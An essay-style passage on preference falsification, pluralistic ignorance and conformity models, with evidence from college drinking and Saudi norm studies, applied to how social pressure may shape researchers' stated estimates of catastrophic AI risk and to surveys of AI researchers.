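In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, the writer Tom Slee (2012) objects that nobody can diagnose preference falsification until an uprising has happened. Before that, he argues, a nation of people hiding their views looks the same as a nation of contented citizens. An analyst can therefore read his own opinions into other people's silence. Slee accuses Kuran of doing this by treating public support for affirmative action in America as hiding private opposition. He also asks how the theory would apply to Nazi Germany, where no successful uprising revealed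 what people had thought.

Slee also doubts that dissent gets safer as more people join it, because a government can ignore a small protest but not a large one. Protesting in Tiananmen Square did not become safer as the crowd grew. This objection is a serious problem for a theory of revolutions, but less so where the penalty is ridicule or exclusion by colleagues, because colleagues who join the dissenters stop punishing them.

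Kuran answers the charge that his theory explains revolutions only in hindsight by arguing that it makes a prediction that could fail. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), he argues that revolutions will keep surprising people because preference falsification is so common. A theory that accurately predicted revolutions, including their timing, would refute this. The sociologist Randall Collins, writing in the same symposium, thought that good theory and data did make prediction possible, and gave his own forecast of the Soviet Union's demise as an example. In Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, Kuran supported his view with the Arab uprisings of 2011, which began after a Tunisian vegetable seller set himself on fire.

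The reply answers only part of the objection. Further surprises support the claim that revolutions are hard to predict. But informational cascades would also produce surprises, so the surprises don't show that the citizens of any particular country were hiding their views, which is what Slee doubts.

Slee goes too far, though, in saying that nothing distinguishes the two nations beforehand, because hidden views can be detected without an uprising. Braghieri found a difference between what students said anonymously and what they said when others might see their names. Econlib reports weaker evidence: in confidential interviews, 88 per cent of 1,452 students at two American universities said they had pretended to be more progressive than they were. The students were asked whether they had ever done so, and a single occasion would justify a yes.

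Even a very good anonymous survey of how many people are hiding their views doesn't measure their thresholds, meaning how much company each person needs before speaking. The first and fourth societies in the table of ten each have one open dissenter, and a survey might find nine secret ones in both. It would still have to establish the threshold of each of the nine, who may not know it themselves. The sociologist Charles Kurzman, in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation*, argues that explaining a revolution implies that someone who had known the causes would have expected it. If the people living through it were confused about what was happening, he suggests, an accurate account of their experience may count against every such explanation, including one that gives each of them a fixed threshold.

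## How can a group stay wrong about its own members' views?

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group misjudge what most other members privately think. Preference falsification can cause it, because people who hide their views mislead one another as well as outsiders. Those who hear only the official view tend to take it as sincere. But a group can also misjudge its members' views when nobody is hiding anything.

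The best-known example concerns drinking at American colleges. In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published research on students at Princeton. The main result, which Schroeder and Prentice (1998) summarise in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, was that students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student and than their own friends. A representative group can't, on average, be less comfortable than its average member, so if the students reported their own feelings honestly, they were wrong about other people's. They also overestimated how much the others agreed with one another.

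In an earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz, almost two thirds of students thought it was fine to get drunk occasionally if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities, and fewer than 20 per cent chose either of two more permissive statements as their own view. Yet over 60 per cent thought one of those two described the general attitude on campus.

A group's mistaken belief about its members' views can become partly true. In Prentice and Miller's research, male students gradually moved their own attitudes towards the one they wrongly attributed to the average student.

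Some students may have hidden their discomfort, but heavy drinkers are also easier to notice. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* quotes Michael Haines, who co-authored a study of more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges. He thinks students judge by the few most visible drinkers. Pluralistic ignorance therefore doesn't prove that students felt pressure to conform.

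### Wanting to look typical

*Conformity Concerns*, by the economist Orzach (2026), models how conformity pressure could make such a mistake last, even when everyone can see what everyone else does. People choose in turn how much of something to do, such as how much to drink, after seeing all the earlier choices. They are unsure about a fact, such as how safe alcohol is, and about their peers' average taste for the activity. Each person has some private evidence about the fact, and her own taste is a clue to other people's.

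Each person wants her choice to suit the fact and her own taste, but she also wants others to think that her taste is typical. Her loss from choosing a is

(a − γθ − v)² + κ(b − µ)²

Here θ is the fact, v is her taste, b is the taste others attribute to her, and µ is the group's true average taste. The number γ, from 0 to 1, is how much the fact matters on that occasion, and κ is the strength of her wish to look typical. Since she doesn't know θ or µ, she minimises her expected loss.

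In the simplest case, everybody already knows θ and µ. We can set both to zero, so that a and v measure distance from what is typical. If observers infer from her choice a that her taste is ra, her loss is (a − v)² + κ(ra)², and her best choice is a = v/(1 + κr²). The observers are right only if r = 1 + κr², which has a solution only if κ is at most 1/4.

At κ = 0.16, r is 1.25. Each person acts on 80 per cent of her taste, and observers correctly scale up what they see. At κ = 0.3, there is no such equilibrium. If observers took choices at face value, each person would act on 77 per cent of her taste. Once observers allowed for that, any departure from the norm would look larger to them, so she would cut back to 66 per cent. After their next correction she would cut back to 59 per cent, and the process would never settle. The only stable outcome is pooling, in which everyone makes the same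 choice.

### Why the pressure grows

Uncertainty about θ and µ gives people some protection from being judged for their tastes. A student who drinks little may have heard something about the dangers of alcohol, so observers can't be sure that she dislikes drinking. If she does dislike it, she will also guess that other people like it less than they seem to, and will worry less about being seen to drink little. But the group learns something from each revealing choice, which removes some of this protection.

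Suppose that everyone knows the fact, that only the average taste is uncertain, and that the group's initial guess about the average is as informative as knowing one member's taste. Orzach's formulas then give the following limits.

| Earlier choices that revealed a taste | Highest κ at which the next choice reveals one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| Very many | 0.25 |

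At κ = 0.32, the first three people reveal their tastes, and everyone from the fourth on makes the same choice. Even if a million people follow, the group's shared estimate of its average taste still rests on three people and the original guess, so its standard error stays at half the spread of individual tastes.

Orzach proves a similar result when the fact is also uncertain. If κ is above 1/4, choices stop being informative after a finite time, and the group remains unsure about both the fact and its own average taste. If κ is 1/4 or less, the group eventually learns both.

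These people can choose any amount, unlike the diners in an informational cascade, who had only two restaurants to choose from. When people can vary their choices by degrees and don't care what others think of them, even small differences in their choices usually reveal some of what they know, so learning continues. In Orzach's model, learning stops because people want to look typical.

The model explains why a group might stay wrong, but not why students so often err in the same direction. In the model, the group's shared estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Orzach suggests that students at different colleges make the same mistake because they all see the same celebrities drinking.

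### Acting alike and looking alike

Orzach's result depends on people wanting to seem similar to others. If they wanted only to make similar choices, they would learn the truth in the same model, however strong that wish was.

Suppose a student would like 12 drinks a week, the others have 2 on average, and she cares nine times as much about matching them as about suiting herself. She has (12 + 9 × 2)/10 = 3 drinks. Anyone who knows how strong the pressure is can work out what she would like: 10 × 3 − 9 × 2 = 12. The pressure shrinks the differences between people but doesn't remove them, much as in Buechel and colleagues' model.

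A student who wants 12 drinks but has only 3 to look typical gains little, because observers who can infer her preference will judge her by it. She can hide it only by drinking exactly as much as everyone else. Loury had described people in public debate as having the same fear of seeming atypical.

The contrast is less sharp when people have few options. Weatherall and O'Connor's agents want only to act alike, yet their groups can stay wrong indefinitely, because an agent choosing between two options can't move slightly towards the one she prefers. Observers also need to know how strong the pressure is. Braghieri's students differed in how much they shifted their answers, which makes it much harder to infer their private views from those answers.

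### Facts about the world and facts about each other

In Orzach's model, once a group is pooling, telling one member something in private has no effect. That member is then in the same position as someone who already had strong evidence, and such people already keep to the common choice.

Public information about the fact doesn't end the pooling either, at least if the group's uncertainty about the fact is unrelated to its uncertainty about tastes. It makes matters worse, because once everyone knows how dangerous alcohol is, nobody can attribute an unusual choice to different evidence.

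Public information about peers' tastes can sometimes make choices informative again. It weakens the pressure to conform by making observers less ready to revise their opinion of someone because of what she does. But it also strengthens the pressure by removing the cover that came from disagreement about the average taste. The first effect can outweigh the second only if the group is unsure enough about the fact. In the case in the table, everyone knows the fact, so news about the average would strengthen the pressure. If κ is above 1/4, no limited amount of information of either kind frees the group permanently.

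Even if pooling continues, the news can change what everyone does. An accurate survey of tastes would help the group settle on a choice that suits its members better. News about the fact may have less effect than expected, because people also use it to reinterpret past choices. If they learn that alcohol is more dangerous than they thought, they infer that those who drank anyway must have liked it more than they had assumed. Orzach suggests that this inference could even outweigh the direct effect of the news. It can't do so with the choices the model generates at the start, because people give their own taste more weight than their evidence about the fact, but it could still cancel much of the effect.

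Making choices less revealing of people's tastes also helps. Orzach gives the example of non-alcoholic beer, which lets people drink less alcohol without anyone noticing. If choices were fully private, everyone could follow their own tastes, but nobody would learn from anyone else.

### Telling students about each other

Schroeder and Prentice ran their experiment with first-year students at Princeton during their first week of classes. The students watched a seven-minute video of social scenes involving alcohol and then talked in groups for 20 minutes. In some groups, the leader told them that students overestimate one another's comfort with drinking, and they discussed why. The other groups discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol.

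Of the 452 students who took part, 143 answered a questionnaire four to six months later. Those who had learned about the misperception reported 3.10 drinks a week, 39 per cent fewer than the 5.05 reported by the others.

This is a large effect for a single short discussion, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The result was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the students reported their own drinking. Schroeder and Prentice assigned whole groups to one discussion or the other but analysed the students as individuals, which can overstate certainty when members of a group influence one another. The university also objected to leaving any students without a discussion, so there was no comparison group without one, and the experiment can't rule out that the discussion about responsible decisions increased drinking.

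It is also unclear whether the discussion of the misperception worked by correcting beliefs. On a scale from 1 to 11, the new students had rated their own comfort at 6.98 and the average student's at 7.76. By the follow-up this gap had shrunk, but no more among students who had learned about the misperception than among the others. Schroeder and Prentice think the discussion instead weakened the norm's influence. After the talk about responsible decisions, students who greatly feared disapproval drank more than average, whatever they thought their peers' attitudes were, but after the talk about misperception such students did not.

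Orzach cites the experiment as showing that information about peers works better than information about health risks. But the comparison groups mainly discussed personal choices, along with the effects of alcohol, so they are a poor test of what health facts alone would do.

Larger efforts have had mixed results. *Misperceiving the College Drinking Norm and Related Problems* (Perkins, Haines and Rice, 2005) found relatively few colleges where students who had seen prevention information had more accurate perceptions of drinking. Those colleges had less high-risk drinking, but a correlation can't show that the information was the cause. In 2009, DeJong and colleagues reported that a randomized trial of publicity campaigns about drinking norms did not replicate the benefit they had found in an earlier trial.

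### Telling Saudi men about each other

The evidence from Saudi Arabia is stronger. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area and knew, on average, 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, the men guessed that 63 per cent of their session would agree, even though the best guess in each session won $20.

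Bursztyn and colleagues showed a random half of the men the true figures for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service for women. Three to five months later, the researchers reached about three quarters of the men by phone.

| Outcome | Men not told | Men told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5 per cent | 32.0 per cent |
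| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8 per cent | 16.2 per cent |
| Wife had been to an interview for one | 1.1 per cent | 5.8 per cent |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4 per cent | 9.4 per cent |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the last is not. Orzach writes that women's work outside the home rose by 36 per cent, but that figure is the increase in sign-ups. The experiment clearly changed what couples tried to do, but it was too small to show whether more of the women found work.

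The men might have exaggerated their support to please the researchers. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues asked half of a national sample of about 1,500 men only how many statements on a list they agreed with, not which ones. By comparing lists with and without the statement about women's work, they estimated support at 80 per cent, compared with 82 per cent when they asked directly. In another survey, men who often discussed the subject with male friends and relatives misjudged others' views only slightly, while those who rarely discussed it misjudged them badly.

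A further experiment involved about 300 women who had shown interest in doing telephone interviews from home. A survey company offered them a choice between that job and a similar one outside the home that paid 20 per cent more. Telling some of them about men's support raised the share who chose the outside job from 18 to about 33 per cent, and the share who turned up for it from 15 to about 26 per cent.

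These results show that beliefs about other people's opinions can restrain behaviour. They fit Orzach's mechanism less well, because the men saw the figures on their own phones, and in the model private news of this kind changes nothing. Bursztyn and colleagues also did not test whether information about the economic benefits of women's work would have worked as well.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, found that both men and women again underestimated support for women's work. The pattern differed markedly for questions about how a mother's job affects her family, so people who misjudge their peers on one question may not misjudge them on a closely related one. The survey didn't retest whether correcting the mistake changes behaviour.

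### Models with two opinions per person

Tastes in Orzach's model are fixed. In other recent models, each person has a private opinion and a public one, and both can change as she watches what others say or do.

*Why Do Opinions and Actions Diverge?* (Song, Cvetkovic and Su, 2025) represents opinions and actions as numbers from 0 to 1. Each person first updates her opinion by averaging it with the other people's actions that are close enough to it. She then chooses an action between her new opinion and the group's average action. Suppose her opinion is 0.3, her last action was 0.6, and three other people's actions are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. If she ignores actions more than 0.25 away from her opinion, her new opinion is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5)/3 = 0.4. The group's average action is 0.6, so if she weights it and her opinion equally, she chooses 0.5.

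A person's action differs from her opinion whenever she gives the group's behaviour some weight and her opinion differs from it. If she took everyone's actions into account, her opinion would soon move to the average and she would sincerely agree with the group. When Song and colleagues added a few people who never compromised on a new practice, the rest sometimes adopted it and sometimes rejected it. In some runs, the group enforced a norm that was unpopular in private.

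*Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice* (Kamińska, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) models opinions on a yes-or-no question. When a person reconsiders what to say, she usually consults a few randomly chosen neighbours. If she has been saying what she thinks, she starts hiding her view only if all of them publicly disagree with her. If she has been hiding her view, she states it when at least one of them publicly shares it. Suppose she consults four neighbours, and one neighbour in ten publicly shares her view. If she has been open, she starts hiding her view 66 per cent of the time, and if she has been hiding it, she states it 34 per cent of the time. When three in ten publicly share her view, the figures are 24 and 76 per cent.

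People in this model can also change their private opinion when the neighbours they consult are unanimous. In one version, they can adopt the neighbours' opinion whatever they have been saying in public. In the other, they adopt it only if they are already expressing it in public. How often people revise their private opinions, compared with their public ones, makes little difference in the first version. In the second, it affects whether the group reaches agreement and can determine whether agreement breaks down gradually or abruptly.

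*Inferring Private Network Structure from Public Opinions in Two Layer Opinion Dynamics* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses two networks. The first shows whose statements influence what a person thinks, and the second shows whose statements influence what she says. Her next private opinion is a weighted average of her initial private opinion, her current one and other people's statements. Her next statement mixes her private opinion with what people are saying. Some weights can be negative, because a person may move away from the views of someone she distrusts.

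Suppose two people start with private opinions of 0 and 1. Each repeatedly updates her private opinion, giving half the weight to her initial opinion, a quarter to her current opinion, and a quarter to the other person's last statement. She then states an opinion halfway between her own and the other person's statement. Their private opinions settle at 0.2 and 0.8, but they state 0.4 and 0.6, so a listener would think they agree much more than they do. If they gave no weight to their initial opinions, their private opinions and statements would all converge on 0.5.

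Wu and colleagues ask whether an observer who hears only people's statements can work out who influences whom in private. At first, the record leaves up to two explanations for each person, because someone who holds on to her private opinion can look like someone who keeps repeating her last statement. The start of the discussion usually shows which explanation is right. If everyone keeps some attachment to her initial opinion, one error-free record that is long enough identifies both networks for almost every set of starting opinions. In the rare exceptions, two people can make the same statements whether one of them privately trusts or distrusts the other.

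The records must be long and very accurate. A single discussion among 50 people would need at least 102 rounds. In simulations without errors, the method found every link among 50 people. Wu and colleagues then added random errors to 400 short discussions. When the errors were 0.5 per cent as large as the normal variation in statements, the method still found nearly all the links, but its estimates of their strength were off by about 22 per cent. With 1 per cent errors, the estimates were off by about 35 per cent. Real statements are much noisier than those in the simulations, and nobody follows one formula with fixed weights.

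## What would conformity do to stated estimates of AI risk?

Many people who work on AI will state a probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This risk estimate is nicknamed p(doom). Two groups matter most here. Mainstream machine learning builds systems that learn from data, and it includes most researchers at AI companies. The AI safety community is a smaller, close-knit group trying to prevent serious harm from AI, and some of its members work at the same companies. Suppose that the normal answer is "about 1 per cent" in a machine learning department and "about 40 per cent" in a safety group. Both figures, and everything calculated from them, are invented.

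A researcher acts on her opinion when she chooses what to work on, signs an open letter or resigns. She makes a declaration when she gives a number in an interview or survey. Signing is partly an action and partly a declaration, because the signature can affect her career and the letter states an opinion. The bandit problem relies on repeated trials, which are impossible for human extinction, so the models of declarations fit risk estimates better.

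Weatherall and O'Connor's model still fits how researchers choose what to work on. A machine learning researcher who privately thinks a safety problem is serious, but works on something more respectable, leaves her colleagues without experiments that might have persuaded them. A member of a safety group who doubts a well-known argument for catastrophe, but never tests it, does the same.

A resignation is hard to dismiss as talk because the person gives up a job. It also changes whose approval she needs, so she may speak more frankly than before. Colleagues can add their own declarations. After a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, colleagues still at the company publicly endorsed the researcher's warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

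### Whose approval counts

A speaker's neighbours here are the people whose approval she wants, which excludes people whose work she merely reads. A machine learning researcher's neighbours might be her manager, her co-authors and the reviewers of her papers, while those of someone in AI safety might be colleagues, funders and friends.

In these models' terms, the person running a survey can also be a neighbour whose view respondents conform to. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a reader trying to explain some surprisingly high answers repeats a suggestion that respondents knew the survey's author thought the risk was high, and may have moved their answers towards his view.

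Nobody seems to have mapped who seeks whose approval in AI, but *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps who writes papers with whom. Across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, 83.1 per cent of co-author links stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, a field concerned with present harms such as biased systems. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of links within a field to 90.7 per cent.

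This looks like the clique structure that lets groups stay divided in Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations. But Roytburg and Miller also found that 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the cliques are less separate than the main figure suggests. The study also compares safety only with ethics, so it doesn't show how far safety researchers are cut off from the rest of machine learning.

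### Shading a number

Suppose a speaker wants to be honest but dislikes standing out. Let p be her private estimate, s the estimate she states, and n the local norm, meaning the estimate she takes to be normal among her neighbours. In the model by Buechel and colleagues, she chooses s to minimise

(1 − w)(s − p)² + w(s − n)²

where w, which they write as δ, is the weight she gives to fitting in. The squares mean that a large departure from either her belief or the norm bothers her much more than a small one. The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which is where (1 − w)(s − p) + w(s − n) = 0. Solving for s gives the rule by which their speakers shade what they say:

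s = (1 − w)p + wn

With w = 0.5, a speaker who privately thinks the risk is 10 per cent says 5.5 per cent where the norm is 1 per cent, and 25 per cent where the norm is 40 per cent. Two speakers with the same belief would therefore seem to disagree widely.

The second norm moves her by 15 percentage points and the first by only 4.5, because 40 is much further from 10 than 1 is when the distance is measured in percentage points. This doesn't mean that pressure to overstate risk is stronger than pressure to understate it. If she split the difference in log odds instead, she would say about 3 per cent in the first group and 21 per cent in the second. Her stated odds would then be too low by a factor of 3.3 in the first group and too high by a factor of 2.4 in the second.

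A listener who knows w and n can recover the private estimate exactly:

p = (s − wn)/(1 − w)

A stated estimate of 25 per cent corresponds to a private estimate of (25 − 20)/0.5 = 10 per cent. In the group where the norm is 1 per cent, the same statement would correspond to a private estimate of 49 per cent.

Listeners rarely know the weight w. The next table shows what a listener would infer from each statement if she knew the norm but had to guess w.

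| Listener's guess at w | Private estimate behind "5.5 per cent" (norm 1) | Private estimate behind "25 per cent" (norm 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 0.2 | 6.6 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 0.5 | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 0.6 | 12 per cent | 2.5 per cent |

She can tell which way to correct, since the true estimate is always further from the norm than the stated one, but she can't tell how far. If everyone had the same w, she might learn it from experience. But Ye, Qin and colleagues (2018) use the same formula in *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions* and let w differ from person to person, as some people are less inhibited than others or have more status to protect. They found values that reproduce all three kinds of response Asch recorded. That is a fairly weak test, because each simulated person has two adjustable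 numbers, but Asch's subjects plainly did vary. When listeners can't tell who is shifting their stated views heavily toward the norm, they lose information, as Braghieri found with students.

Listeners also need to compare estimates of the same thing. According to *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, published figures differ in how doom is defined, what period they cover and what conditions they depend on. Some of the difference between two people's estimates may therefore come from these variations rather than from their beliefs or conformity pressure.

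### What holds a norm in place

So far the norm has been a fixed number, but if it is the average of what people say, it changes as their statements do. Suppose everyone privately thinks 10 per cent, the norm starts at 1 per cent, and w is 0.5 for all. They say 5.5 per cent, which becomes the new norm, so next time they say 7.75, then about 8.9, and soon they are all saying very nearly what they think. More generally, if everyone shades equally towards the average of everyone else's statements, the group's average statement ends up equal to its average belief, because the errors from individual shading cancel out.

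A lasting bias in the average therefore needs an anchor, such as a company's official position, the views of funders or reviewers outside the group, or a core of members who won't change their estimates. If a fifth of a large group always says 1 per cent while the rest privately think 10, the rest end up stating 8.5 per cent. If that fifth always says 40 per cent, the rest end up stating 15. Unequal pressure can also bias the average, for example if people with high estimates have more to lose by stating them.

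A norm survives much more easily when people can only choose between two answers. Someone who can only call the risk "high" or "low" can't move slightly towards her real opinion. In Mohseni and Williams's model, people who care about agreement at least as much as truth never contradict unanimous neighbours.

### Weighing "high" and "low"

Suppose half the members of a group state their real judgement and the other half repeat the norm, "low", whatever they think. Each member's private judgement is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

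If the risk really is high, a randomly chosen member says so with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If the risk is low, she says "high" with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Hearing "high" should therefore multiply a listener's odds that the risk is high by 0.35/0.15, or 2.33. That is exactly what a statement from someone known to be candid would be worth, because nobody in this group says "high" to fit in. (Mohseni and Williams's lone dissenter is worth more, but here all private judgements are equally strong.)

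"Low" is much weaker evidence. A member says it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 if the risk is low, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if the risk is high, so hearing it multiplies the odds of low risk by only 0.85/0.65, or 1.31. Ten members who all say "low" raise those odds by a factor of about 15. A listener who assumed all ten were candid would multiply the odds by 2.33 each time, raising them by a factor of about 4,800.

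| Share who just repeat "low" | What one "low" does to the odds of low risk | What ten do |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 2.33 | × 4,800 |
| Half | × 1.31 | × 15 |
| Nine in ten | × 1.04 | × 1.5 |

Ten people saying "low" sound the same in every row. A listener can judge which row applies only from other information, such as how the same people answer in private.

The mistake can reverse the conclusion. Suppose seven of ten members answer "low" and three answer "high". Taken at face value, the answers favour low risk by about 30 to 1. If half the group is repeating the norm, the same answers favour high risk by about 2 to 1, because three "high" answers are more than such a group would usually produce if the risk were low.

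The same holds in reverse where the norm is "high". In a safety group where half the members repeat "high", each "high" multiplies the odds of high risk by 1.31 and each "low" multiplies the odds of low risk by 2.33. Ten members saying "high" favour high risk by 15 to 1, but if three of the ten say "low", the group's statements favour low risk by 2 to 1. A sceptic who applies the discount only to safety researchers, or a safety researcher who applies it only to the companies, can reach almost any conclusion she wants.

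Dissent is weaker evidence if a few people dissent for its own sake. Suppose half the first group repeats "low", a tenth always says "high", and the remaining 40 per cent are candid. A "high" then multiplies the odds by 1.73 instead of 2.33. Listeners may also discount dissent because of what they think it reveals about the speaker. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) formally models which statements damage a speaker's reputation, though the model is narrower than Loury's account. A "high" might mark someone as an activist at an AI company, and a "low" might mark someone as an industry apologist in a safety group. Listeners who react this way disregard the most informative statements.

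### What pressure should leave behind

If pressure shapes stated estimates, it should leave traces, though other causes can leave some of them too.

| What to look at | Where the norm is low | Where the norm is high |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous and attributed answers | Anonymous estimates are higher | Anonymous estimates are lower |
| People who leave for another employer or community | Their stated estimates soon rise | Their stated estimates soon fall |
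| Timing of public dissent | Warnings come in clusters | Expressions of doubt come in clusters |
| People with ties to both communities | Few warn in public | Few express doubt in public |

The most direct test is to compare anonymous estimates with public ones. Buechel and colleagues cite Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 follow-up to Asch's experiments, in which people conformed less when they didn't have to answer publicly. The effect may not show in the average, because without an anchor upward and downward shading cancel out, but the spread should still change. If the norm is 1 per cent and w is 0.5, two colleagues who privately think 2 and 20 per cent would publicly say 1.5 and 10.5, so anonymity would double the gap between them. Among Braghieri's students, the gap between liberals and the rest was one and a half times as large in private as in public.

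Anonymity should have the opposite effect between communities, narrowing the gap between their stated estimates. If machine learning researchers privately average 5 per cent and safety researchers 15 per cent, and each group publicly states estimates halfway between its private views and a fixed norm (1 per cent and 40 per cent respectively), their public averages would be 3 and 27.5 per cent. An anonymous survey would then reduce the gap from 24.5 percentage points to 10.

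Buechel and colleagues assume that people adjust what they say faster than what they think. On that assumption, the speaker with a private estimate of 10 per cent could go from saying 5.5 per cent to saying 25 per cent within weeks of moving from a machine learning department to a safety group, without having learned anything about AI. In Ye and colleagues' model, her private estimate would also move towards what her new colleagues say, but only part of the way if she stays attached to her original view.

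In Kuran's theory, people speak up in clusters because each has a threshold for speaking, and each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. Ye and colleagues' model has a milder version of this effect. When one person becomes more resistant to pressure, that affects what everyone else in the network says. Long silences are as important a sign of conformity as the clusters, because steady dissent from a few people, year after year, would suggest that speaking up had never been very difficult.

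The prediction about people who link the communities needs the most care. Weatherall and O'Connor's agent between two cliques kept quiet, in effect, because most of her neighbours were on one side. A researcher at an AI company with one friend in a safety group is in that position. According to Mohseni and Williams, someone with equal ties to both sides should be unusually frank, because the pressures on her cancel out. The sociologist David Krackhardt expected such a person to have a harder time. Dekker (2006), in *Measures of Simmelian Tie Strength, Simmelian Brokerage, and, the Simmelianly Brokered*, summarises his argument that belonging to several cliques causes stress because a member faces several sets of expectations at once.

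The two views differ partly because speakers in Mohseni and Williams's model must always pick a side, and the whole community hears them. A real person can decline to give a number, or can tell her machine learning colleagues 5.5 per cent and her friends in AI safety 25 per cent. A record of what she has told each audience would therefore be more revealing than a count of her public dissents.

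## Are high risk estimates held back in machine learning and at AI companies?

If pressure keeps risk estimates low in machine learning, researchers should give higher numbers in confidence than in public. The large surveys of the field record only confidential answers, not what the same people say under their own names. They can still show whether researchers privately hold high estimates.

### What researchers answer in confidence

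Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts since 2016, and she explains the methods in its *FAQ*. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues report on a larger survey from University College London (UCL), in which they asked about worries instead of probabilities.

| | AI Impacts | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
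| Date | 2023 | June–July 2024 |
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Question | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | Median of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording | 3.4 per cent named existential risk |

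AI Impacts showed each respondent one of three versions of its question, chosen at random. The median answer was 5 per cent for AI advances in general, 5 per cent for the next 100 years, and 10 per cent for catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control AI. Similar questions in 2016 and 2022 also had medians of at least 5 per cent. Grace ran another survey in 2024, and the FAQ lists its results as "coming soon".

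In the UCL survey, existential risk ranked well below malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Only 9 per cent of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

Researchers can be answering honestly in both surveys. A researcher might see a 5 per cent chance that AI causes extinction and a 90 per cent chance that it makes fraud much worse. If she worries most about what is likely, she will name fraud as her main worry. Another researcher with the same beliefs might multiply 5 per cent by eight billion people, get 400 million expected deaths, and name extinction. Together, the surveys suggest that few researchers rank their worries by expected deaths, and few people in any profession do.

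The 3.4 per cent also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Another 4.0 per cent of answers concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want and whether they can stop it if it doesn't. Adding every answer about advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment brings the total to 12 per cent at most, since one answer could fall into several categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story", though she still considers such fears a small part of researchers' concerns.

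The UCL result is some evidence against the idea that many researchers are hiding serious fears about AI. Respondents could write anything they liked, and their colleagues wouldn't see it, yet only about 126 of the 3,718 who answered the question wrote about existential risk. The proportion was about the same in industry as in universities. But "industry" covers far more than the few companies that build the most powerful systems, and both surveys were done before the events that alarmed those companies' staff in 2026.

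### Who asked, and who answered

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys object to their questions and funding. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, says that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen.

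AI Impacts has received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Grace replies that she has little reason to please anyone because money for this work is easy to find, and that much of the money is used to pay respondents so that the sample is representative.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Grace agrees that the answers aren't reliable forecasts, but she thinks they matter because they refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

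Worried people may also have been more likely to reply. About 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the survey. If those who would estimate the risk at 5 per cent or more were three times as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up half of the respondents but only a quarter of the field. Grace gives good reasons to doubt that the bias was this large. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, and people who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median of 5 per cent.

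The UCL survey isn't obviously more representative. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts every survey started. The responses they analysed amount to about 4 per cent of the invitations.

Grace also sent invitations under different logos, including those of organisations well known for worrying about AI, and found no systematic difference in response rates. This tested only who replied, so it doesn't rule out that some respondents shifted their estimates towards what they thought the sponsor believed.

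### Do researchers have a number to hide?

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, has pointed out that the risk estimates machine learning researchers give in surveys don't match how they come across in public. People who saw a 5 per cent chance of losing everything would presumably sound more alarmed. Conformity pressure could explain the mismatch, but one reply is that many researchers have no real estimate and give a number only because surveys require one.

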